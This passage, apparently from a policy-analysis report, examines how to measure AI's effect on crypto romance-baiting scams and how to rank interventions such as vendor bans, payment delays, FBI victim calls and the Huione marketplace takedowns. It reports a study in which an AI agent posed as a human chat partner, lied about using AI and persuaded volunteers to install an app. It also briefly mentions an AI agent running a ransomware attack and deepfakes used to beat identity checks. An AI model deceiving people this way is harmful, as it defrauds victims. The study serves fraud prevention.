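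According to the Chainalysis chapter in Asia Times, some phishing kits probably cost less than $500. If buying one multiplied revenue by 688, an ordinary scam earning $719,000 could spend $500 and earn $495 million. Much more likely, a few huge operations buy kits and accounts because they need them to operate at that scale. If the 4.5 were the effect of AI, the 688 and the 238 would also have to be the effects of their purchases, and AI would be by far the least useful of the three.

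A simple example shows how size alone can produce the gap. Suppose there are 1,000 scams and AI tools have no effect on revenue at all:

| | Number of scams | Revenue each | Share that buy AI tools | Buyers | Non-buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large scams | 100 | $5 million | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Small scams | 900 | $400,000 | 3% | 27 | 873 |
| Average revenue | | | | $3.15 million | $0.70 million |

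In the example, buyers earn 4.5 times as much as non-buyers, and both averages are close to those Chainalysis reported. The result would be the same if the vendor sold a product unrelated to AI.

The same ratio could arise even if the tools had a large effect. Suppose they raise revenue by half, but only 20% of the large scams buy them. Buyers then average $3.54 million and non-buyers $0.79 million, and the ratio is again 4.5. An analyst could tell the two cases apart by comparing large buyers with large non-buyers. In the first case both earn $5 million, and in the second the buyers earn $7.5 million and the non-buyers $5 million. The analyst would have to sort scams by their revenue before the purchase, because sorting by revenue afterwards would hide the effect of a tool that turned a small scam into a large one.

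Scammers also buy AI bundled with other tools. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for the nonprofit C4ADS, examined two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. One, the 007TG suite, listed 13 products. Some offered AI translation and automated replies, while others supplied temporary phone numbers, virtual payment cards or internet addresses that hide the user's location. If a scam compound bought the whole suite, its payment to the vendor wouldn't show which of these products mattered.

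Incomplete address coverage can also make scams that pay AI vendors appear to earn more than other scams, even when all of them buy the same tool and earn the same amount. Suppose 100 scams each take $1 million, spread evenly over ten addresses, and each pays an AI vendor from one of the ten. The tracing firm knows eight addresses for half of the scams and two for the other half. It will see the AI payment for about 40 of the well-covered scams, which appear to earn $800,000 each, and about 10 of the poorly covered ones, which appear to earn $200,000 each. The firm would report that AI buyers earn an average of $680,000 and the rest $320,000, a difference of about two to one.

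### AI users in the comparison group

The "other scams" in Chainalysis's comparison can include scams that used AI, because tools bought through ordinary payment channels don't appear on the ledger and some tools are free. In July 2025 the face-swap seller Haotian AI launched a free Telegram service for swapping faces in photographs. According to Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025), it already had more than 21,000 active members.

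AI use may be close to universal in romance baiting. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. The interviews covered AI from late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, or had the model translate and polish their own. The researchers found interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the 34 aren't a random sample, but if a large share of workers didn't use AI, at least one of the 34 would probably have said so.

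If AI raises revenue, AI users among the unmarked scams make the measured gap too small. Suppose AI doubles a scam's takings from $500,000 to $1 million, and half of the unmarked scams use it. The unmarked scams then average $750,000, and the measured ratio is about 1.3 instead of 2. This error works in the opposite direction to the error from scam size, and nobody knows how large either is. If nearly all the unmarked scams use ChatGPT, the comparison is between scams that pay a specialist vendor in cryptocurrency and scams that get their AI some other way, rather than between scams with and without AI.

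### Before and after a purchase

Chainalysis probably holds better data for separating the effect of AI tools from the size of the scams that buy them. It can see when each payment to a vendor took place and what the buyer received before and after. If buyers go from $10,000 a day to $15,000 after the purchase, while similar scams that haven't bought anything go from $10,000 to $14,000 over the same weeks, the estimated effect is the $1,000 difference, or about 7%. The other $4,000 is growth that would have happened anyway. The two groups should also have been growing at the same rate before the purchase, because scammers may buy tools when they are about to expand for other reasons, such as hiring more workers.

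In its 2025 report, Chainalysis described a wallet that paid an AI vendor on 22 October, then received proceeds of a romance-baiting scam on 25 and 31 October. The firm also compared total payments to AI vendors on Huione's marketplace with the inflows of five major romance-baiting scams. When payments to the vendors rose, the scams' inflows rose 2 to 11 days later, and payments to the vendors rose again 20 to 27 days after that. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that scammers are reinvesting their proceeds in AI.

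The delay is too short to capture most of the tool's effect. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers spend weeks or months building trust, so a victim who pays three days after the scammers buy the tool had almost certainly been talking to them before the purchase. The tool could still have helped at the end, for instance in a video call that reassured a hesitant victim.

The full cycle lasts 22 to 38 days, or about a month. Monthly subscriptions or sales targets would produce the same pattern whether or not the software worked. Scams and vendors also share holidays. Burns Koven reports that inflows to romance-baiting scams drop during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, and Chinese-language vendors presumably take the same week off.

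A vendor's sudden closure would be more informative, since its customers don't choose the date. 007TG shut down in December 2025 and blamed hackers. An analyst who knew its wallets could check whether its customers' revenue fell compared with that of scams using other suppliers. However, Di Girolamo notes that the public trading groups of Tudou Guarantee, a large scam marketplace, went quiet at about the same time, so a fall in revenue might also reflect the loss of the customers' launderers.

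### What a 4.5-fold effect would do to the totals

If AI multiplied a scam's revenue by 4.5, total scam revenue should have risen noticeably as AI spread. According to Burns Koven, scammers received more than $12 billion in each of the past five years, and the projected $17 billion for 2025 would be a record. The annual total has therefore varied by at most about 42%, while chatbots went from obscure to routine. If a third of scams, average in size, had adopted AI and earned 4.5 times as much as a result, the total would have more than doubled.

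The number of separate romance-baiting scams that TRM Labs tracks grew by 164% in the year to August 2026, while losses reported to the FBI grew by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025. The periods and sources differ, and TRM may have become better at finding scams, but these figures also don't suggest that the average operation is earning several times more than before.

This doesn't rule out a large benefit to individual buyers. Police action and public awareness may have held the total down, and coverage changes from year to year. Also, if a buyer uses AI to defraud someone who would otherwise have lost the same savings to another scammer, the buyer's revenue rises but total losses don't. Even a perfect measurement of AI's effect on a buyer's revenue would therefore overstate the losses attributable to AI if some of the extra money came from people other scammers would have defrauded.

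### What the vendors earn

Vendors' revenue is easier to measure than the effect of their products on scams, since an analyst only has to add up what the vendors' wallets received. Chainalysis found that sellers of scam technology on Huione's marketplace took in at least $375.9 million in 2024, about 3% of the $12 billion that the firm now attributes to scams that year. Only part of that revenue came from AI, because the total also covers stolen personal data, web hosting and social media services. These vendors also often buy from one another, so some of the money may be counted twice.

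Chainalysis reports that AI vendors' revenue grew 1,900% from 2021 to 2024, "based on a compound annual growth rate". If 1,900% is the growth over the whole period, revenue rose 20-fold. If it is the growth per year, revenue rose 8,000-fold. AI vendors can't have earned more in 2024 than all the technology vendors together, so the second reading is possible only if they took in less than about $47,000 in 2021. Either way, revenue grew rapidly from a tiny base.

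AI vendors also accounted for a small share of the trade by number of payments. Chainalysis counted 2,345 transfers in 2024 among scams and four types of vendor on Huione. Scams paid mostly for social media services, while AI vendors and data vendors had the fewest transfers. Direct payments from scams to AI vendors that year probably numbered in the hundreds at most, which is a small sample for comparing types of scam.

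Totals for whole marketplaces are much larger and are almost no use for measuring AI payments. CryptoSlate's *Telegram takes down $35 billion black-market networks, but illicit operators plan comeback* reports an estimate by the tracing firm Elliptic that Huione's marketplace, later renamed Haowang Guarantee, processed more than $27 billion in stablecoins. Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* cites Elliptic's later finding that two successors, Tudou Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee, together handled close to $2 billion a month. That figure includes money laundering, stolen data and fake investment websites as well as deepfake tools. Huione's technology vendors averaged about $31 million a month in 2024, so if the successors had a similar mix, scam technology of all kinds would make up less than 2% of their trade.

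The best figure for a single AI vendor is for Haotian AI, whose software changes a person's face live on video calls. 404 Media's investigation, *'HELLO BOSS'*, found that Haotian had brought in more than $4 million, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. It also found that the software was probably built on open-source face-swapping tools, and that customers were really paying for technical support. The 404 Media reporter joined a Microsoft Teams call and watched another person, using a gaming laptop, appear with the reporter's face.

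Frank on Fraud describes Haotian as the face-swapping tool that most romance-baiting call centres use. If that is roughly right, $4 million is very little, not much more than the $3.2 million Chainalysis gives as the average revenue of one AI-linked scam.

### What vendor revenue can measure

Multiplying an AI vendor's revenue by another tool's ratio of theft to cost is not a reliable way to estimate harm. Lighthouse, the phishing-kit seller behind the fake toll texts, earned about $1.5 million against an alleged theft of $1 billion, or about $667 stolen for each dollar spent on the kit. Applied to Haotian's $4 million, the same ratio gives $2.7 billion, but there is no reason to apply it, because a phishing kit collects the victim's card details by itself, whereas a face-swapping tool helps with a few minutes of a fraud that may last for months. Even for Lighthouse, the ratio measures how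 little the kit cost relative to the alleged theft, not how much of the theft depended on it.

Vendor revenue is also a poor guide to how many scammers use AI, because prices change. If 10,000 buyers pay $200 each in one year and 40,000 pay $50 each the next, the number of buyers has quadrupled but revenue is still $2 million. Haotian's free service could lower the company's revenue while adding thousands of users. Prices will probably keep falling for software that competitors can build from open-source code.

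Analysts can't assume that every wallet that paid these vendors belongs to a criminal. Both sets of software that Di Girolamo studied were marketed as tools for Chinese businesses expanding abroad, although Di Girolamo argues that scammers were the likely intended customers, citing features for hiding the user's identity. Some AI tools are also not used on victims. 007TG also sold CloudSeven, which takes random screenshots of workers' desktops and uses AI models to report on their behaviour. A compound that bought only CloudSeven would still count as a buyer of AI.

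Counting a vendor's customers would be more useful than totaling their payments. Chainalysis found several payments that matched the $200 advertised price of one vendor's face-changing service, which suggests they were separate purchases. The number of distinct buyers each month would show roughly how the use of paid face-swapping tools changes over time and give a minimum number of users. An analyst would have to watch for buyers who use a new address each time, since they could be counted more than once.

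The price is also a minimum for what the buyer expects the tool to be worth, since nobody pays $200 for software that they expect to add less than $200 to their profit. The tool may be worth much more than its price, because competition can push the price of even a very valuable tool down to almost nothing.

Vendor wallets may be most valuable as a way to find scams. By listing everyone who paid a face-swap vendor, an analyst can get leads that don't depend on victims coming forward. Cable and colleagues found unknown ransoms in a similar way, by starting from a negotiator's payments. Each lead would need checking, but scams found this way could improve the tracing firms' coverage.

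### Experiments with AI and human operators

Experiments avoid the problem of size because the researchers decide who gets the AI. Gressel and colleagues ran one on the trust-building stage of romance baiting. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent.

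The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. The researchers added software that split long replies into short bursts, inserted small typos, delayed responses and started new conversations after a silence. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app in place of the fake investment platform.

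Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app for the AI and 18% for the human. They also rated the AI higher on a combined measure of trust, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007), and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant asked the partner about using AI and accepted the explanation that he was typing between work projects. Twenty of the 22 correctly identified the AI, but only after the researchers told them that one partner had been an AI.

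The difference in installations appears to be 10 people against 4, so it is less certain than the percentages suggest. Because everyone received both requests, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would arise about 18% of the time. The requests also differed, because the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app.

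The human partners were a weak comparison for the AI. They were university recruits with six hours of training who did the chatting as part of their regular work. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice and face far greater pressure. The AI may have won partly because it was available all day and could be more attentive than someone with other things to do, although it would have the same advantage in a compound where each worker handles dozens of victims. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

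Installing a free app is also very different from sending $60,000. The ratio of 46% to 18% is about 2.6, but that doesn't imply a 2.6-fold increase in losses. In all of the insiders' accounts, once the victim trusted the scammer, senior staff took over and asked for the money. The experiment didn't test that stage, and because the volunteers had to keep chatting, it can't show how many people would have ignored the first message.

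The comparison also differs from the choice that scam compounds make. The insiders described people working with ChatGPT, and none reported an AI running the whole trust-building stage alone. TRM Labs wrote in August 2026 that victims' conversations had moved from scripted human operators to AI chat, so full automation may have advanced since the interviews. An experiment that gave a chatbot to some trained operators and not to others would be closer to what compounds were doing at the time of the interviews.

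Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to replacing workers with AI models, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model access. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building. If models become cheap enough to take over those jobs, a few dozen staff could do the work of 300. Operators' profits could then rise without any change in what victims pay, as they could if a chatbot replaced a compound's translators.

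## Using the estimates to choose interventions

Governments, exchanges and AI developers can't act against every scam, and total losses are a poor guide to where their effort will do the most good, because they don't show how much a particular measure would prevent. Suppose one type of scam takes $10 billion a year and the best measure against it prevents 0.1%, or $10 million. Another type takes $500 million a year, and a measure that costs the same prevents 10%, or $50 million, which is five times as much.

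A better quantity is avertable loss, which is the loss a measure would prevent after scammers have adapted to it. It is the product of four numbers:

- The loss touched is what victims lose to the scams that the measure can reach. A freeze on stablecoins can't reach a bank transfer.
- The AI-attributable share is the part that wouldn't have occurred without AI. It matters only for measures that work by taking AI away from scammers. An exchange that stops a payment saves the victim's money whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages, so its share counts as 100%.
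- The share blocked is how much of the remaining loss the measure stops at first.
- The share not displaced is how much of the blocked money scammers fail to recover by switching to other tools, suppliers, payment methods or victims.

### A ranking with invented figures

In this hypothetical example, a government is choosing between acting against AI vendors and briefly delaying suspicious withdrawals from cryptocurrency exchanges. Every figure below is invented except the $14 billion, which is Chainalysis's scam total for 2025.

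| | Action against AI vendors | Payment delay at exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Loss touched | $2 billion | $14 billion |
| AI-attributable share | 10–50% | Not applicable |
| Share blocked | 30% | 2% |
| Share not displaced | 30% | 50% |
| Avertable loss | $18–90 million | $140 million |

The delay is the better choice even though it stops only 2% of the money. At least half of the $2 billion would have gone to scammers without AI, and the vendors' customers switch suppliers and recover 70% of what the action blocks.

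Most of these inputs are guesses, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

| Change | Action against vendors | Payment delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18–90 million | $140 million |
| All scam losses are 2.5 times as large | $45–225 million | $350 million |
| Scammers recover 40% of what the vendor action blocks, not 70% | $36–180 million | $140 million |
| The delay blocks 0.5%, not 2% | $18–90 million | $35 million |
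| Participating exchanges handle only 40% of scam payments | $18–90 million | $56 million |

TRM Labs' estimate of $35 billion is 2.5 times Chainalysis's $14 billion. Using one instead of the other doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies both results by the same amount.

Less displacement could put the vendor action ahead, but only if AI accounts for much of the loss. If the AI-attributable share is 10%, the action can't save more than $60 million, even if no customer finds another supplier. The delay no longer has a clear lead if it blocks only 0.5% of the money or if few exchanges take part, because its result then falls inside the range for vendors. A government in this position would learn more by asking exchanges how many customers cancel a payment after a delay than by commissioning another estimate of the world total.

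The formula leaves out the drawbacks of each measure. If a measure delays flagged payments and one in five is a scam, four honest customers wait for every victim the delay might help. Adding up the savings from different measures can also double-count, because a delay and a phone call from the FBI might each save the same victim's money.

### Account bans, identity checks and freezes

AI developers can close the accounts of people who misuse their models, and they publish some of what they find. TRM Labs summarises several of these findings from 2025 and 2026. Anthropic found someone selling ready-made ransomware for $400 to $1,200. It also found an extortionist who used its coding tool against at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Google's threat-intelligence team documented AI-assisted malware that rewrites its own code to avoid detection.

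AI developers can see what criminals ask a model to do, which analysts can't learn from a blockchain. But this information gives little idea of losses, because criminals may demand money without receiving it. In July 2026, for example, the security firm Sysdig disclosed an attack in which an AI agent broke into a network and encrypted its files without a person directing the technical work. According to TRM, the victim had no reliable way to pay.

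For scams, bans could affect a lot of money, since all 34 compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. But a banned scammer can open another account, or switch to another company's model or an uncensored model sold by criminals. Suppose bans affect $5 billion, 20% of it attributable to AI, and at first block half of that 20%. If 90% of the blocked amount is displaced, the bans save $50 million, but if 95% is displaced, they save only $25 million. When displacement is this high, a small error in the estimated rate changes the savings by a large factor.

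A developer could help measure that rate. Chats sometimes contain a scam's website or payment address, and if the developer shared these with a tracing firm, the firm could compare the change in the scam's daily takings after the ban with the change in those of similar scams. Without this cooperation, the number of closed accounts measures the developer's effort, not the money saved.

Scammers also use AI when they cash out through exchanges. Exchanges ask new customers for identity documents and often for a liveness check, in which the customer moves in front of a camera to prove that a real person is there. TRM reports that criminals buy AI-generated identity packages to open accounts and use deepfakes to pass these checks, sometimes to release coins that an exchange has frozen. Better checks would affect the cash-out, after the victim has already paid, so they reduce victim loss only if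 the money gets stuck where police can return it, or if scams become less profitable and operators give up.

Displacement is probably high here too. Deepfake detectors don't stop money mules, who have real faces and real documents, and guarantee marketplaces offer wallets with no meaningful identity checks. TRM considers the human networks that turn coins into ordinary money to be the bottleneck. An analyst can see on the ledger that coins reached an exchange, but not how the account holder passed the identity check. An exchange could find out by reviewing the accounts it has closed for laundering and counting how many were opened with a faked face.

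Freezes leave the clearest record, because anyone can see on the ledger how many coins a stablecoin company has frozen. Burns Koven cites a freeze of $47 million from romance-baiting scams in the Asia-Pacific region, after an earlier freeze of $225 million. These amounts are an upper limit on what the freezes directly saved victims, who benefit only from money returned to them.

Scammers have also adapted to freezes by moving funds faster and into coins that are harder to freeze. TRM Labs found that the average value in scam-linked wallets declined sharply across 2024 and 2025, so each freeze catches less. These changes are some evidence that freezes hurt scammers, who otherwise wouldn't bother with the extra swaps, but they don't show that victims paid any less.

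### Warning people before they pay

Exchanges can warn a customer who is about to pay a known scam address. Burns Koven told senators that customers go ahead more often than not, because they trust the scammer more than the exchange. The exchange then lacks a legal basis to hold the money. She proposed letting banks, exchanges and stablecoin companies hold suspected scam payments, with protection from liability.

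The closest thing to evidence on the share blocked comes from her employer, Chainalysis, which says its fraud-detection product, Alterya, prevented more than $300 million in losses over 12 months. That is about 2% of the firm's $14 billion scam total, the same share as in the invented example. This comparison is rough, because Alterya also covers ordinary payments, and Chainalysis doesn't say whether it excluded victims who later paid by another route. The claim that exchanges cut fraud by "up to 60%" gives only the best case.

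Operation Spincaster, another Chainalysis programme, shows how easily the losses linked to an intervention can be mistaken for losses it prevented. Across six countries, 19 public agencies and 18 exchanges worked through more than 7,000 leads on wallets that scammers had compromised, linked to about $187 million of losses. They used the leads to close accounts and seize funds, but most of the $187 million was already gone.

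Through Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, the FBI looks for fraud victims who are still paying. *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes proactively calling victims* (Ward, 2025) describes agents using social media and public cryptocurrency transactions to find victims, then phoning them. A public ledger has no names on it, so the agents presumably need an exchange's records to learn whom to call. Victims may also distrust the FBI's warning. WRTV's *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible* quotes a victim who mistook the FBI's email for a scam.

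FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* gives results for the FBI's notification programme, which has notified over 8,000 people and reduced losses by over $500 million since it began. In 2025, it saved the 3,780 people it notified an estimated $225 million, or about $59,500 each. If the 22% who already knew about the fraud saved nothing, the average for the others is about $76,300.

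Those savings depend on how much more the victims would have paid, which nobody can observe. An FBI agent told WRTV that the average loss in these cases was about $140,000. If victims had already paid that much by the time of the call, the FBI is assuming that they would have paid roughly 50% more. That is plausible for victims whom scammers are pressing for "taxes" and "fees", but too high if many were about to run out of money or become suspicious on their own.

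The FBI could test this without denying anyone help. When agents find more victims than they can phone in a day, they could call them in random order. They could then use exchange records to compare how much money warned and not-yet-warned victims sent to the scam over the next few days.

Even at half its claimed savings, Level Up would have prevented more losses than the hypothetical vendor action would in its best case. It works the same way whether or not the scammer used AI, so the FBI doesn't need to know what share of the fraud is attributable to AI. Displacement should also be lower than for vendors, because a scammer who loses a victim worth $60,000 has to spend weeks or months on a new one. The program also has benefits that can't be measured in dollars, such as the FBI's referral of 38 of the people it reached in 2025 to a specialist for suicide intervention.

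### Huione after the Telegram removals

The actions against Huione, the Cambodian group behind the biggest guarantee marketplace, are among the largest and most closely watched taken against scammers' suppliers. In early May 2025 the US Treasury's FinCEN found the group to be of "primary money laundering concern" and proposed to cut it off from American banks. On 13 May Telegram removed channels belonging to the marketplace, Huione Guarantee (by then renamed Haowang Guarantee), and to its rival Xinbi. FinCEN's final rule, *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), followed in October. It bars US institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for Huione, which foreign institutions use to access the American banking system.

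TRM Labs has described the effects of the removals twice, with very different findings. *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* covers the following weeks, and *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* looks back from early 2026. The table adds the firm's monthly figures for Huione's payment company, Huione Pay.

| Service | Soon after the removals | In later data |
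|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | Rose from $30 million a day to $40 million, then returned to $30 million | Down nearly 100% |
| Tudou Guarantee | Up nearly 70-fold | Down about 74% |
| Xinbi Guarantee | Up almost 90% | Still nearly double its earlier level |
| Huione Pay | Up 50%, then about 10% above its earlier level | $4.7 billion in July 2025, $803 million in November, about $100 million in December |

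An analyst who stopped measuring in the summer would have concluded that the removals achieved nothing. The vendors moved to Tudou, in which Huione had bought a 30% stake in December 2024, and kept the same wallets. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that the tracing firm Elliptic found no lasting decline in total guarantee-market volume a month later. Another tracing firm, Global Ledger, found that Huione's wallets moved 10.13 billion USDT on Tron after the Treasury's May action.

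Huione Pay had fallen 98% from its July peak by December, but so much happened within a few months that nobody can say how much any one event contributed. The peak came two months after the Telegram removals and the Treasury's proposal, and four months after Cambodia reportedly revoked the company's licence. In October the US and UK sanctioned Prince Group, prosecutors charged its chairman, and FinCEN issued its final rule. By 2 December Huione Pay had halted withdrawals after an apparent bank run. TRM says it isn't clear whether the run resulted from the measures against Huione and Prince Group.

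Part of the fall may also reflect a change of name. According to FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026), H-Pay took over Huione Pay's business. By November 2025, H-Pay signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches, and a Huione Pay hotline told a journalist to use H-Pay's app. If H-Pay collected money at addresses that TRM hadn't yet labelled, the measured inflow would drop even where customers had simply moved to H-Pay. The collapse was at least partly real, though, since H-Pay had its own bank run that December and asked depositors to accept deferred payment.

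Cambodia reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026, and FinCEN expects another successor. It has proposed extending the rule to any company that takes over Huione's assets or business under a new name. To estimate the paperwork this would cause, FinCEN needed the probability that a new successor would be identified in a given year. It had no data, so it assumed 50%.

#### How much of the trade moved

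*Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary by Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, for the British defence think tank RUSI, says that Tudou handled a further $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. If nearly all of that came after the removals, Tudou averaged around $60 million a day, equal to TRM's figure for Huione Guarantee's 2024 peak. The two firms may count differently, but on these figures displacement in 2025 was nearly complete.

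It may have been less complete after Tudou closed. Elliptic had earlier estimated that Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month. Robinson's 2026 figure for Xinbi is $35 million a day, or about $1 billion a month. So up to half of the trade may have disappeared or moved to the smaller markets that TRM says are absorbing a growing share. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) cites Robinson as saying that about as many markets were operating as before.

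Vendors can move easily because few of them depend on one market. Burns Koven says that most advertise on several platforms, and that Huione's vendors carried on "largely uninterrupted". *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), an academic study of Telegram sellers who offer criminals hosting and similar services, found that the most active seller posted only 3.43% of the advertisements. It concludes that sellers would mainly lose visibility, new customers and trust if a community were removed, and warns that the volume of messages doesn't show what a takedown would achieve.

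Telegram's own behaviour also limited the effect of the removals. Xinbi returned soon afterwards, and Telegram told critics it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee markets because they offer Chinese users a way around capital controls. Xinbi still prepared for another ban by promoting a different messaging app and its own wallet service.

The UK sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026, and the US followed in September, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the US government seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets and obtained a warrant for the Telegram channels. The seizure equals about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade. Losing the channels could matter more, though Huione's vendors needed only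 weeks to settle elsewhere.

#### From marketplace volume to victims' losses

All of these figures measure trade between criminals. Most of that trade is laundering, so closing a marketplace mainly targets launderers, and the AI-attributable share applies only to the small part that involves AI vendors. Victims benefit only if scams take less money from them. Chainalysis's total for 2025 was a record despite the removals in May, but it might have been higher without them, so the record doesn't show that the removals failed.

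A tracing firm could use data it already holds to check whether the shutdowns reduced payments from victims. Before May 2025, some scams relied on Huione's vendors and others on Xinbi's. If victims' payments to the Huione group fell relative to the Xinbi group in the weeks when vendors were moving, the difference would be an estimate of the loss averted. The May comparison is less clear because Telegram removed both markets' channels on the same day. Tudou's closure in January 2026 allows a clearer comparison because Xinbi stayed open.

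TRM still calls action against guarantee services a high-impact strategy, partly because investigators can trace money more easily once it stops passing through a marketplace's shared wallets. Easier tracing also complicates the measurement. If removing a marketplace helps analysts find more scam addresses, the measured total for scams can rise after a successful action.

### Figures that change as people repeat them

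People choosing between interventions often start from a number in a news report or database, where it may no longer describe what the original source measured. For example, the OECD incident entry that links the whole $14 billion to AI-driven scams also describes a surge in "cases", when the 1,400% rise Chainalysis reported was in inflows to impersonation scams. The page has a disclaimer that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views, which is easily lost when someone cites the figure as the OECD's.

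Quinn's article in the trade publication DIGIT presents TRM's total for all illicit cryptocurrency activity as "more than $150 billion lost" to AI-enabled fraud. Nearly half of that total, about $72 billion, went through the rouble stablecoin A7A5. TRM's estimate for all fraud, with or without AI, is less than a quarter of the article's figure.

A small change in wording can also have a large effect. The Hacker News reported Chainalysis's ambiguous 1,900% growth figure for AI vendors as a compound annual growth rate, which implies an 8,000-fold rise in three years.

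Sometimes the source itself overstates what its estimates show. Burns Koven's testimony has the heading "$17B stolen in 2025", although the $17 billion is a projection. The testimony also presented the 4.5-fold gap between scams with and without AI vendors to senators as evidence that AI makes scams more effective. But large scams buy more of everything, so the gap may partly reflect their size.

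Tracing firms' figures do reach other policy documents, at least on crypto crime in general. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites Chainalysis's 2026 crime report among its sources, but the advisory focuses on sanctions evasion through stablecoins, not AI fraud.

The case against Huione suggests that regulators can act without a reliable estimate of total losses. Under the law behind its rule, FinCEN considers how far an institution serves money launderers, how much legitimate business it does and whether the action would work. To show that H-Pay was Huione under another name, FinCEN pointed to licences, shop signs, a similar logo and a notice on a door. An inflated loss estimate would have made little difference to this decision, but it does more harm when an agency is dividing a budget between AI fraud and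 other problems, because the split depends partly on the size of each problem.

### Harms that leave a trail

TRM argues that on-chain trends are a reasonable proxy for how AI is changing crime in general, because the same people, tactics and incentives drive crime with or without cryptocurrency. This argument is strongest for romance baiting, where the same compound may take either stablecoins or bank transfers, and weak for frauds like the one against Arup, whose $25.6 million went through bank accounts. Cryptocurrency was involved in 55% of the losses reported to the FBI for 2025, but in about 83% of the losses in complaints that mention AI, so crypto losses aren't a representative sample of either.

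An agency that ranks measures by traced losses will neglect those that protect bank customers. Suppose scams take $5 billion by bank transfer, and a delay at banks would block 5% of that, but half of the blocked losses would shift to other channels. The delay would avert $125 million in losses, nearly as much as the $140 million averted by the delay at exchanges, but an analyst who works only from ledger data would put the bank figure at zero.

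Ledger data can also make a measure look better than it is. If exchanges delay suspicious payments and scammers respond by asking for bank transfers, the traced total falls, and the delay appears to have prevented fraud equal to the entire drop. Chainalysis itself reports that some fake-job scammers have already stopped using cryptocurrency. Anyone testing a measure at exchanges should therefore check bank complaints over the same months.

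The tracing firms also have a commercial interest in the policies they recommend. Burns Koven asked Congress to direct regulators to encourage fraud-prevention technology "such as Chainalysis Alterya", her employer's product. Elliptic helped the US Secret Service with the Xinbi seizures, and its founder calls for governments to make stablecoin companies freeze wallets used by guarantee markets. These interests don't make the advice wrong. The firms have published most of the evidence that vendors survive takedowns, though demand for tracing continues when vendors move elsewhere.

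The case for ledger data is strong in some respects. Burns Koven points out that one payment to a scam can lead investigators to hundreds of others, including payments from victims who never complain. Other records are harder to connect, because American victims can report to several agencies and banks don't see the suspicious-activity reports that other banks file. A transfer also appears on the ledger at once, while a complaint may arrive months later. In Level Up, that speed lets the FBI call people while they still have money to lose.

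The advantage holds only for addresses that somebody has already identified, often through a complaint. Gomez and colleagues warn that an underestimate, like the scanners' figure for DeadBolt, can make a group look unimportant and draw investigators away from it, while an overestimate can waste their time on a minor one. They recommend also looking at other signs of a group's size, such as the number of its malware samples in circulation. For a scam, the equivalent might be the number of websites it uses or the number of complaints that describe the same script.
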